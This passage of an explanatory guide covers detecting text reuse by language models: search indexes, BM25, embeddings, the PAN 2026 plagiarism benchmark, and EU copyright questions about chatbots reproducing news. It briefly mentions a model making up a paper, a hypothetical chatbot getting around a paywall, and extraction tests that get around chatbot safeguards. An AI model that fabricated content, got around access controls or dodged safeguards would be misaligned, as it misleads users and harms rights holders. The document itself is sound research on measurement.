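To support a claim that a method reduces reuse, a developer needs at least one lexical and one semantic measure, calculated on the same prompts before and after applying the method. The lexical measure should tolerate small edits. Both measures need controls from text the model can't have copied. The developer should also report perplexity or another measure of quality on ordinary text.

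If both the lexical and semantic scores fall to the level of the controls and quality doesn't drop, the method has probably reduced the reuse that those measures can detect. If only the lexical score falls, someone needs to read the pairs with high semantic and low lexical similarity. These may be paraphrases or translations, or independent texts on the same topic. The reader should look for details the topic doesn't require and points that follow the source's order for no obvious reason.

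Reading a random sample is usually enough to estimate how many outputs are paraphrases. Suppose 356 of 1,000 outputs have high semantic and low lexical similarity to the source, and a reader who checks a random 100 of them finds 30 paraphrases. The estimate for all 356 is then about 107 paraphrases, with a 95% range of roughly 75 to 140.

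## Searching for an unknown source

Every score described so far compares an output with a known source, but a teacher with a suspicious essay often has only the essay. Finding the source then takes two stages. In candidate retrieval, a program searches a large collection and returns a short list of possible sources. In close comparison, it scores the output against each text on the list.

Retrieval has to be fast, so it searches an index built in advance instead of reading the whole collection each time. Close comparison can take longer because it covers only a few texts, but it can't find a source that retrieval missed.

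### Exact search and normalisation

If an output copies its source word for word, a program can search for the copied text in an index such as a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search halves the range left to check, so searching four trillion positions takes about 42 steps. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses this kind of index to find verbatim matches between the answers of the open OLMo models and all their training data. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

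Exact search can miss a copy because of a single punctuation mark. Liu and colleagues extracted passages from copyrighted books, then searched for the 50 longest from each book in two collections of web text totalling about 8 trillion tokens. On average, exact matching did not find 61% of a book's passages in either collection. When the search ignored case and punctuation (normalisation), that figure fell to 26%. For passages longer than 150 words, the share not found fell from about 90% to about 13%.

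Quotation marks were a common cause, because one copy of a book may have curly marks and another straight ones. This also helps explain why longer passages were missing more often. If one word in 50 has a mark that differs between copies, a 50-word passage has a 36% chance of matching exactly, and a 150-word passage only 5%.

Liu and colleagues treat the missing passages as evidence that companies trained their models on complete books, not just extracts from web pages. The 61% figure overstates that evidence, and the 26% figure probably does too. For example, a website in the collection contained one passage from the novel *Divergent*, but the passage counted as absent even after normalisation because stray formatting and other page data interrupted the text. Stronger evidence is that 80 of the 81 books appear in at least one of two well-known pirated collections, although this shows only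 that complete copies were available.

Normalisation doesn't help when the words themselves change. In code, a copier can rename every variable without affecting what the program does, and each new name ends a matching run. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared *OLMoTrace* with a method that first retrieves candidates by embedding and then compares fingerprints, which are sets of hashes of small pieces of code. It scored both by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. *OLMoTrace* did better on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it was 30 to 45 points behind on a 100-point scale because the renamed variables broke the code into short runs that many programs share.

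### How BM25 works

BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query can be a few typed words or an entire suspicious paper. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* gives the standard formula, which adds up one value for each query word t:

score = Σ log(N/n) × (k + 1)f / (k(1 − b + b × L/A) + f)

Here N is the number of texts in the collection, n is the number that contain t, and f is how often t occurs in the text being scored. L is the length of that text, and A is the average length of texts in the collection. Typical settings are 1.2 to 2 for k and 0.75 for b.

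BERTScore can use the same logarithm to weight words by rarity. In a collection of 100,000 articles, a word found in ten articles, perhaps "beryllium", has a weight of 9.2, while a word found in 5,000, perhaps "telescope", has a weight of 3.0.

The rest of the formula limits the effect of repetition and length. With k at 1.2 and a text of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its weight by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier never reaches 2.2, so a text can't rank first just by repeating one word. A single occurrence multiplies the weight by only 0.71 in a text twice the average length, because long texts contain more words of every kind.

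BM25 is fast because its index lists the texts that contain each word, so the program can ignore any text that shares no words with the query. But with the lighthouse source as the query, BM25 would probably rank the unrelated sentence above the paraphrase, as ROUGE does.

BM25 scores are useful for ranking candidates but hard to interpret on their own, because they have no fixed maximum and the same pair of texts gets a different score in a different collection.

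### Embedding search

An embedding index stores one embedding for each text in the collection. The program embeds the query and returns the texts whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's. This could match the lighthouse paraphrase to its source even if the two share no nouns, though it would also return other texts about lighthouses. A single embedding has to represent everything in a long article, so developers often split articles into paragraphs and index each one separately.

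### Why small error rates matter

A false-positive rate that is harmless when checking a single pair can produce more false matches than true ones in a search. The test described in the next part has 20 million possible pairs of papers and articles, of which only 614 are true matches. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unmatched pairs would produce about 2,000 false matches.

Ranking avoids this problem at the retrieval stage, because the program passes on a fixed number of candidates whatever their scores. The close comparison that follows still needs a low false-positive rate. If it checks 100 candidates for each paper and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one that isn't a source, it will probably flag at least one false source for more than 60% of the papers.

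### The PAN 2026 test

For the PAN 2026 competition, Greiner-Petter and colleagues imitated somebody who wants a plausible scientific paper with little effort. They picked groups of related papers and had four models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, turn each group into one new paper:

1. The model merges the abstracts of two source papers.
2. It shortens the result to about a third, so that it reads like a single study.
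3. It writes a full paper from this abstract and the two sources, under instructions to paraphrase and not copy long stretches.
4. If there is another source, the model merges it with the generated paper in the same way.

They kept 200 papers, 50 from each model. Of these, 32 had two sources, 122 had three and 46 had four. Entrants had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. They could return up to 1,000 candidates for each paper, according to the task's web page, PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026).

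The main score was nDCG@10, which measures how close the first ten results come to a perfect ranking, with more credit for important sources and for places near the top. A result at position i with importance r has a value of (2^r − 1)/log₂(i + 1). The score is the sum of these values for the first ten results, divided by the same sum for a perfect ranking. The organisers gave later sources more importance because the first two go through more rounds of rewriting.

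| Method | nDCG@10 | Share of sources in top 10 | Share of sources in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry (team JLP) | 0.799 | 85.4% | 96.3% |
| BM25 | 0.553 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Embeddings (LinQ) | 0.391 | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| Matching numbers | 0.184 | 17.0% | 22.0% |

An nDCG of 0.73 can mean that a system found only one source out of three. With three sources of importance 2, 1 and 1, a perfect ranking scores 4.13 before normalization. Ranking the most important source first and missing the others scores 3, or 0.73 of the maximum. Ranking the other two first and second but missing the most important one gives 0.39 of the maximum. Many of the competition's individual scores cluster at 0.73 because most systems found the last source added and missed the two that the model had merged first. The share of sources found in the top ten is therefore a useful second measure.

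### Why rare words survive paraphrasing

BM25 did better than embeddings even though the models had instructions to paraphrase. The organisers attribute this to the many specific terms in scientific writing, which a paraphraser can't easily replace. "Beryllium", for example, has no everyday synonym. About two-thirds of the test papers were in physics and nearly a third in computer science, and each was long enough to keep many such terms. BM25 would probably have less of an advantage on essays or fiction, where most words have synonyms.

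Numbers should also survive paraphrasing, because models usually leave factual details unchanged. But searching for matching numbers found few sources. Many papers probably contain the same common numbers, and a generated paper that avoids specific results has few numbers to match.

### Searching one sentence at a time

Team JLP used every sentence of a suspicious paper as a separate query. It searched one index with BM25 and another with paragraph embeddings, then combined the ranked lists. The usual way to combine such lists is to give each candidate 1/(60 + position) points for its place in each list and add up the points, which avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosine similarities. The team generated 200 practice papers to tune its settings. In these trials, single sentences worked better as queries than longer passages or the whole paper.

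A paper made from three sources probably has an embedding between theirs, and that embedding can be closer to an unrelated paper on the same broad topic than to any of the three. Each of its sentences is more likely to come from one source.

*Beyond Representational Similarity* measured this effect on the PAN 2026 data with a different embedding model. Searching by sentence raised nDCG@10 from 0.448 to 0.624 for embeddings, but only from 0.496 to 0.505 for BM25. BM25 probably gains less because it already adds up scores word by word, so the words from one source still count when the rest of the paper comes from elsewhere. The LinQ embeddings that scored 0.391 with whole papers reached 0.743 when each sentence was compared with short sections of the articles. The competition's baselines therefore show only that BM25 is better than embeddings when the query is a whole paper.

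### Papers with few traces of their sources

The organisers also tested the systems on a second dataset, which they corrected after publication because another researcher had found invalid queries in it. To create the dataset, they gave GPT-OSS three source papers in a single prompt and had it write a new paper in one step. Nobody filtered the 543 usable results for quality. BM25 scored 0.477 and embeddings 0.450, so the gap narrowed from 0.162 to 0.027. However, embeddings placed more of the sources in the top 100 (78.9%) than BM25 did (73.4%).

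Part of BM25's lead on the first dataset may come from how the organisers chose the papers. Two language models rated each paper partly on how many distinctive, searchable details it contained, and a third used the ratings to make the final choice. This probably favoured papers with many rare terms. Comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of this filtering, because the second dataset also used only one of the four models and gave all three sources equal importance.

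In the first dataset, every system scored zero on one paper written by a small DeepSeek model. Its abstract was about digital health tools and mental well-being, but one of its sources was about using AI to turn stories into videos, and another was about a type of neural network for images. The organisers read the paper, found no obvious connection to the sources, and concluded that the model had made it up.

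This matters because PAN counts a paper as a source if it was in the prompt, whether or not the model used it. A system that fails to link the DeepSeek paper to its supposed sources loses points for an arguably correct answer. The second dataset may contain more such cases, and the organisers ask whether some of its papers contain enough source material to count as plagiarism.

Models also tend to rely on some sources more than others. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) examined 45,000 research ideas that models generated from sets of papers, and estimated how much each paper influenced an idea's motivation, core idea, approach and validation. In 79.3% of the ideas, only one or two papers had the highest influence scores across all four parts.

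When a search finds nothing, a researcher should test it on known paraphrases, as they would test an embedding threshold. They can have a model rewrite some articles from the collection and check how often the search finds the originals.

### Comparing the candidates

Once retrieval has produced a list, a more expensive method can reorder it. *Beyond Representational Similarity* measures how much easier a candidate source makes it for a language model to predict the suspicious text:

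gain = log p(text | source) − log p(text)

If the source raises the probability of a token from 0.01 to 0.5, that token adds log 50, or about 3.9, and if the probability stays the same, the token adds nothing. To reorder candidates, the method averages only the 2% of tokens with the largest gains, so that a few reused passages aren't lost in a long paper. Reordering the top 1,000 candidates from a combined search this way raised nDCG@10 from 0.768 to 0.832.

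Reordering can also make a ranking worse. One PAN team's combination of BM25 and embeddings scored 0.613, but when a second model reordered the results, the score fell to 0.491. Blending the second model's scores with the original ones gave 0.642.

Deciding whether the top candidate is a source is harder than ranking the candidates. On pairs of documents from the 2025 competition, the prediction method flagged 97% of the real cases but also wrongly flagged 20% of the other pairs. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 20 articles in a list of 100, though randomly chosen candidates might be easier to reject.

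Texts on the same topic cause many of these errors. *Beyond Representational Similarity* tested 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, and treated all of them as innocent:

| Method | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.1% |
| Average prediction gain | 62.9% |
| Shared 4-grams | 31.6% |
| Classifier trained on the pattern of gains | 0.125% |

The last figure is only two pairs, but the classifier had trained on 6,400 similar pairs. A test without known copies also can't measure how much reuse the classifier would miss. Some of the articles may have reused the same agency report, in which case flagging them would be correct.

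### Experts who assume plagiarism

People who know a field well can search for a source from memory. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were plagiarized and to look for their sources. Of these, 36 were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had published to showcase their systems. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works.

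Gupta and Pruthi then asked the suspected sources' authors to check every score of 4 or 5. After these checks, 14% of the documents scored 5 and 10% scored 4, so 24% were paraphrased or substantially borrowed. The total was 36% when it included cases where the authors couldn't be reached.

One proposal with a score of 5 used the term "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of its method also matched the paper's step by step. Reviewers in a previous study had seen the same proposal without noticing the source, probably because their job was to rate its novelty and feasibility.

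The 24% could be too low, because the experts had limited time and could easily have missed sources. It could also be too high, because people who are told to find plagiarism may see it too readily. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. The study also didn't include human-written proposals, which borrow from earlier work too. Without knowing how many of those would get a 4 or 5 from the same experts, we can't tell how much worse the AI-generated ones are.

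### Automated detectors on disguised proposals

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detectors on proposals with known sources. They had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as disguised research proposals because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. They then tested both models as detectors with the source paper supplied, with a search of the academic database Semantic Scholar, and from memory alone. On 36 of the proposals, they also tried OpenScholar, an academic search system with 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker.

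| Detector | Plagiarised proposals caught |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, source supplied | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, source supplied | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o, with search | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with search | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| OpenScholar | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin | 0 of 36 |

The drop between the first two rows and the next two suggests that finding the source is the main difficulty. Assuming the models recognised a retrieved source as often as a supplied one, the search found the right paper about 77% of the time for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. GPT-4o may have scored better from memory because it wrote the proposals. With only 36 proposals, OpenScholar and Turnitin could still have a true detection rate of up to about 8%.

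All the proposals were plagiarised, so the percentages measure recall and the test gives no false-positive rate. A detector that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%. Llama 3 8B came close to doing this when *Beyond Representational Similarity* asked it to judge pairs of papers. It flagged every plagiarised pair, but also at least 99.7% of the pairs without plagiarism. The proposal test was also easier than real detection in one respect, because each proposal came from a single paper.

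Searching for an idea is still difficult for systems newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Idea2Prior* (October 2026) tested whether systems could find the right paper from a description of its idea. Its own system had the right paper among its top five results for 16 of 30 ideas, compared with 13 for ChatGPT's Deep Research and 11 for Gemini's. With so few ideas, the differences between the systems could be due to chance, but even the best one missed almost half of the papers.

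## What the scores show about plagiarism and copyright

When a search has found the source and a close comparison has confirmed the reuse, someone still has to decide whether the reuse broke a rule. Plagiarism means presenting another person's words or ideas as one's own, so it depends on acknowledgement. Copyright infringement means reproducing protected expression without the owner's permission, unless the law makes an exception. A high score can therefore be a true detection under one rule and a false alarm under the other:

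| Case | Scores | Plagiarism | Copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay copies a page of Dickens without credit | Wording very high | Yes | No, the copyright has expired |
| A website prints a living poet's whole poem, with credit | Wording very high | No | Probably |
| A paper restates another team's findings in new words, without credit | Wording low, content high | Yes | Usually not |
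| A new story follows a recent novel's detailed plot, with credit | Wording low, content fairly high | No | Possibly |

None of the scores measures whether a text credits its source. An essay that copies the lighthouse sentence has a ROUGE recall of 1 whether or not it puts the sentence in quotation marks and names the author. A plagiarism checker therefore needs a separate step that looks for a citation near each match.

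Quotation marks don't settle the copyright question either. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024), a study by computer scientists and lawyers, explains that the EU's exception for quotations applies only when the writer embeds the quoted text in new text, for example to illustrate a claim or defend an opinion. A chatbot that recites a page on request isn't using it this way, so the exception doesn't apply.

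The rules also differ over words that came from the prompt. A researcher studying memorisation should discard them. But according to Mueller and colleagues, European law treats an output containing protected text as a reproduction whether or not the user asked for that text. If a chatbot fetches a news article and repeats it, a filter for prompt leakage would remove the matches that the publisher is complaining about.

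### Copying without the exact words

In the well-known American case *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), Judge Learned Hand wrote that copyright can't be limited literally to the text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The light edit of the lighthouse sentence, which replaces "ships" with "boats", is such a variation, and most of the overlap scores can detect it.

Anne Nichols lost her copyright suit even though her play *Abie's Irish Rose* and Universal's film *The Cohens and Kellys* were both about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry, and whose fathers quarrel and later reconcile. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that one can describe any play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its incidents, until the description contains only ideas, which anyone may use. He thought that nobody could fix in advance the boundary between those ideas and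 what copyright protects.

Scores that count shared events, such as the one in *COPYBENCH*, depend on how the list of events is worded. "A lawyer defends an innocent man" matches many more stories than "Atticus Finch agrees to defend Tom Robinson". A more general list gives higher scores, but each match is weaker evidence that a story copies protected expression. A researcher who reports shared events as evidence of infringement should therefore publish the list of events.

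### The 160-character limit

Mueller and colleagues wanted a minimum match length with some basis in law, so they chose 160 characters, a figure from a German law on platforms where users upload content. Earlier researchers had counted copied passages above 50 words, a threshold taken from common practice that has no legal force in Europe.

EU law requires upload platforms to block some infringing uploads while leaving users free to quote and parody. German law therefore requires platforms to presume that certain minor uses are legal. A text extract of up to 160 characters can qualify if it makes up less than half of the work and meets some other conditions. The law doesn't apply to language models, but Mueller and colleagues borrow its logic. Since the law doesn't presume that longer extracts are legal, they presume in their experiment that these infringe.

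That last step is a counting convention that doesn't follow from the law. A user who uploads 200 characters loses the presumption but may still have a good defence, such as proper quotation. Extracts under the limit aren't automatically safe, because European copyright law has no general exemption for small amounts. A short extract is protected if it is its author's own intellectual creation. A complete haiku usually has fewer than 160 characters, and the lighthouse sentence has 72.

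In the books that Mueller and colleagues used, 160 characters are about 36 tokens, or roughly 26 words. An exact match of 45 tokens would therefore exceed the 160-character threshold for presumed infringement but fall short of the 50 tokens that researchers usually require to claim extraction.

Their matching rule tolerates small edits. A word may differ between the two texts if the two words before it match, so "one green apple" matches "one green banana". If a model copies 60 words but changes every third one, the whole passage can still match. But if it changes two neighbouring words in every twenty, the match breaks into pieces of about 110 characters, which are too short to count, even though 90% of the words are unchanged.

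Mueller and colleagues asked models to quote from 20 popular books still in copyright and 20 whose copyright had expired. This comparison is the study's most useful feature for separating copying from infringement, because reciting the out-of-copyright books doesn't infringe anything. A model that recites those books but not the protected ones is probably avoiding protected text, while a model that recites neither may have memorized little. GPT-4 did well on this comparison, though all the models tested are now old. OpenGPT-X reproduced little protected text in total but wasn't among the best on the comparison, so its low total probably reflects a limited ability to recite anything.

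The limit applies only to near-verbatim text. Under the German case law that Mueller and colleagues cite, a text can also infringe if it changes the original's wording but keeps its distinctive character and makes the same overall impression. A search for matches above a minimum length can't detect a thorough paraphrase of this kind.

### When a chatbot's answer reproduces a news article

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, is considering a case about text that a chatbot retrieves and rewrites. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers its chatbot Gemini gave about articles on the publisher's websites. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026.

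The claim concerns a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Like Company doesn't claim copyright in the articles themselves. The publishers' right resembles copyright in a way that matters for scores. Szpunar holds that it protects only an article's specific form of expression, since protecting the facts would give publishers a monopoly on the news, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

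On this view, a chatbot's use of an article can infringe in either of two situations:

- The chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression recognisably, to such an extent that the reader no longer needs the original.

Similarity scores cannot detect unlawful access. If a chatbot bypassed a paywall and wrote an answer that shared no phrase with the article, the publisher might still have a claim, and the evidence would be in the server logs.

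The condition about recognisable expression has two parts, copying the article's expression and replacing the article for its readers, and a high score on one doesn't imply the other. A summary that conveys every fact in a short article may leave the reader with no need to open it, but copyright allows this if the summary takes only the facts. A question-answering score can show that an answer replaces the article as a source of information, but not that it copies the article's expression. A copied opening paragraph would get a high ROUGE-L score against that paragraph, but the reader might still want the rest of the article.

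Rijo reports that, in Szpunar's view, paraphrasing alone doesn't exempt an answer from copyright law. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, draws the practical line between summarising facts and retelling an article closely. A retelling that keeps the reporter's order, emphasis and comparisons could be recognisable while sharing few n-grams with the original. To find such cases, someone has to compare the answer with independent reports of the same event and look for choices that the facts don't require.

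The publisher's own example shows that a similarity score can be misleading. One of its sites reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the site's article about Kozsó's plan, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, along with critics' objections. None of this was in the article. The embeddings of the article and the answer would probably be close because both are about Kozsó, dolphins and the lake, but the user's question had already mentioned all three. Questions drawn from Gemini's answer would reveal the difference, because the article doesn't contain the answers to those about the pool. Szpunar found that the example doesn't appear to meet the test for infringement.

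The law on press publications also exempts "very short extracts" without defining their length. Like Company argues that Gemini's answers exceed this limit, according to *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, that summaries which paraphrase within very short extracts fall outside the publishers' right. Szpunar (2026) concludes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the use in this case is not "manifestly free", so the outcome depends on how recognisable the article is in the answer. The Court's press release gives no length in words or characters, so there is no basis for a fixed cut-off such as 160 characters in these cases.

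A threshold for recognisability would have to come from human judgements, and it could depend on who makes them. The Court has used a recognisability test in copyright too, in a case about furniture design. The IPKat's *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment* criticises the judges for not specifying who has to recognise the work, since an interior designer might notice a resemblance that other people would miss. Szpunar's test for news refers to the user who reads the answer, so ordinary readers are probably better annotators for it than journalists, who may recognise their own phrasing in a text that few others would connect with the article.

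One answer is also too little evidence that a chatbot infringes publishers' separate right to control whether others make their articles available to the public. Szpunar advises that a chatbot generally infringes this right when an article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in its answers to questions on the subject. A publisher would need to ask many realistic questions and report the share of answers that pass the threshold, along with the same figure for articles the chatbot couldn't have retrieved, for comparison.

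On this view, the chatbot's provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it. Cornelißen notes that the opinion doesn't specify the measures, and suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of copied passages and a comparison of each answer with the original. An overlap score could be used for that comparison, but it would only detect copied wording.

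The opinion doesn't bind the Court, although the judges often follow such advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, an online timeline, lists the case as under deliberation, and no date is set for the judgment.

### Language models as copyright graders

Some researchers have tried to build legal tests into the score. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) presents PSALM, a set of ten graders based on EU copyright law. Six of them grade similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene and world-building. The other four check for reasons a similarity might be allowed: parody, pastiche, quotation, and stock scenes that any story of the kind would contain.

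Each grader breaks its question into smaller ones, which for narrative voice include the point of view and the narrator's distance from the events. A language model reads both texts and gives each smaller question one of five verbal ratings, and a further step weighs the ratings to reach a verdict. A lawyer can therefore see which ratings led to a high score, whereas a cosine similarity of 0.8 includes no explanation.

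PSALM also uses three overlap scores: exact match, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. Scharrenberg and Sun cite Chen and colleagues in arguing that such scores can miss reused characters and plots. But anyone can recalculate the scores and get the same number, while a language model may rate the same pair of texts differently if the prompt changes.

Fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.2 on translations of historical Dutch literature raised the similarity measured by the graders on every dimension relevant to infringement. An unlearning method, which trains a model to stop producing chosen texts, then reduced the similarity substantially but left detectable traces of style.

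The models' outputs were already somewhat similar in style to the books before fine-tuning, so the traces left after unlearning are evidence of reuse only to the extent that they exceed this earlier similarity. Human-written fiction of the same period and genre would be a further control, because two novelists can both use a first-person narrator and a formal vocabulary without either having read the other.

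The style graders could also flag texts that share no content. In one of them, the judge is told to ignore meaning and compare vocabulary richness, word length and formality. By that standard, the unrelated sentence about the sailor closely matches the lighthouse sentence, since they have almost the same grammatical structure and level of formality. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style apart from the work that expresses it, so a high style score is weak evidence of infringement unless the plot, characters or wording match too.

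Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the link between PSALM's scores and findings of infringement. To justify using language models as judges, they cite results from other tasks. In one study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time when grading answers. In another, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.74 at identifying weaknesses in arguments. Neither result shows that a model can tell a protected plot from a stock one. A direct test would use pairs of works on which courts have already ruled, including cases like *Nichols* in which the similarities were real but not infringing. Famous rulings may be in the judge model's training data, so the test would also need obscure ones.

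### How easily a work can be extracted

Courts have also begun to consider whether the model itself is a copy, apart from its outputs. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT's model incorporated copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion didn't contain copies of its training images. No American court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper published their analysis.

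They expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract in the model's outputs. They consider this the most likely result under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in some of these lawsuits but had stopped by July 2026.

If courts do adopt this approach, they will have to consider both the similarity score and the effort that produced the output. At a probability of 0.1%, the minimum that Cooper and colleagues accept for extraction, a user needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of getting the passage. The copy would still score 1 on ROUGE-L, the same as a copy produced on the first attempt.

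The number of attempts also understates the difficulty for a user who doesn't own the book. A researcher can score 3,000 outputs against the original and pick out the exact copy, but the user has no way of knowing which output is right. Tests of extraction also often prompt the model with the 50 tokens before the passage, which a user without the book couldn't type in. When Llama 3.1 70B regenerated a whole *Harry Potter* novel from its first few words, the prompt gave much less help, so the result is stronger evidence that extraction was straightforward. The bmc@5 procedure gives the model far more help, through fine-tuning and detailed summaries, so its results are weaker evidence of this.

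Averages over many works don't show whether a model contains a copy of a particular work, because it could contain one novel and not another. A plaintiff would need a result for the work in question, with the number of attempts, the text in the prompt, the length of the longest copied passage and any safeguards the tester had to get around. The safeguards could be decisive, because a court might find extraction difficult if it judged the public chatbot but easy if it judged the model's weights alone. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to continue the first *Harry Potter* book after one chapter.
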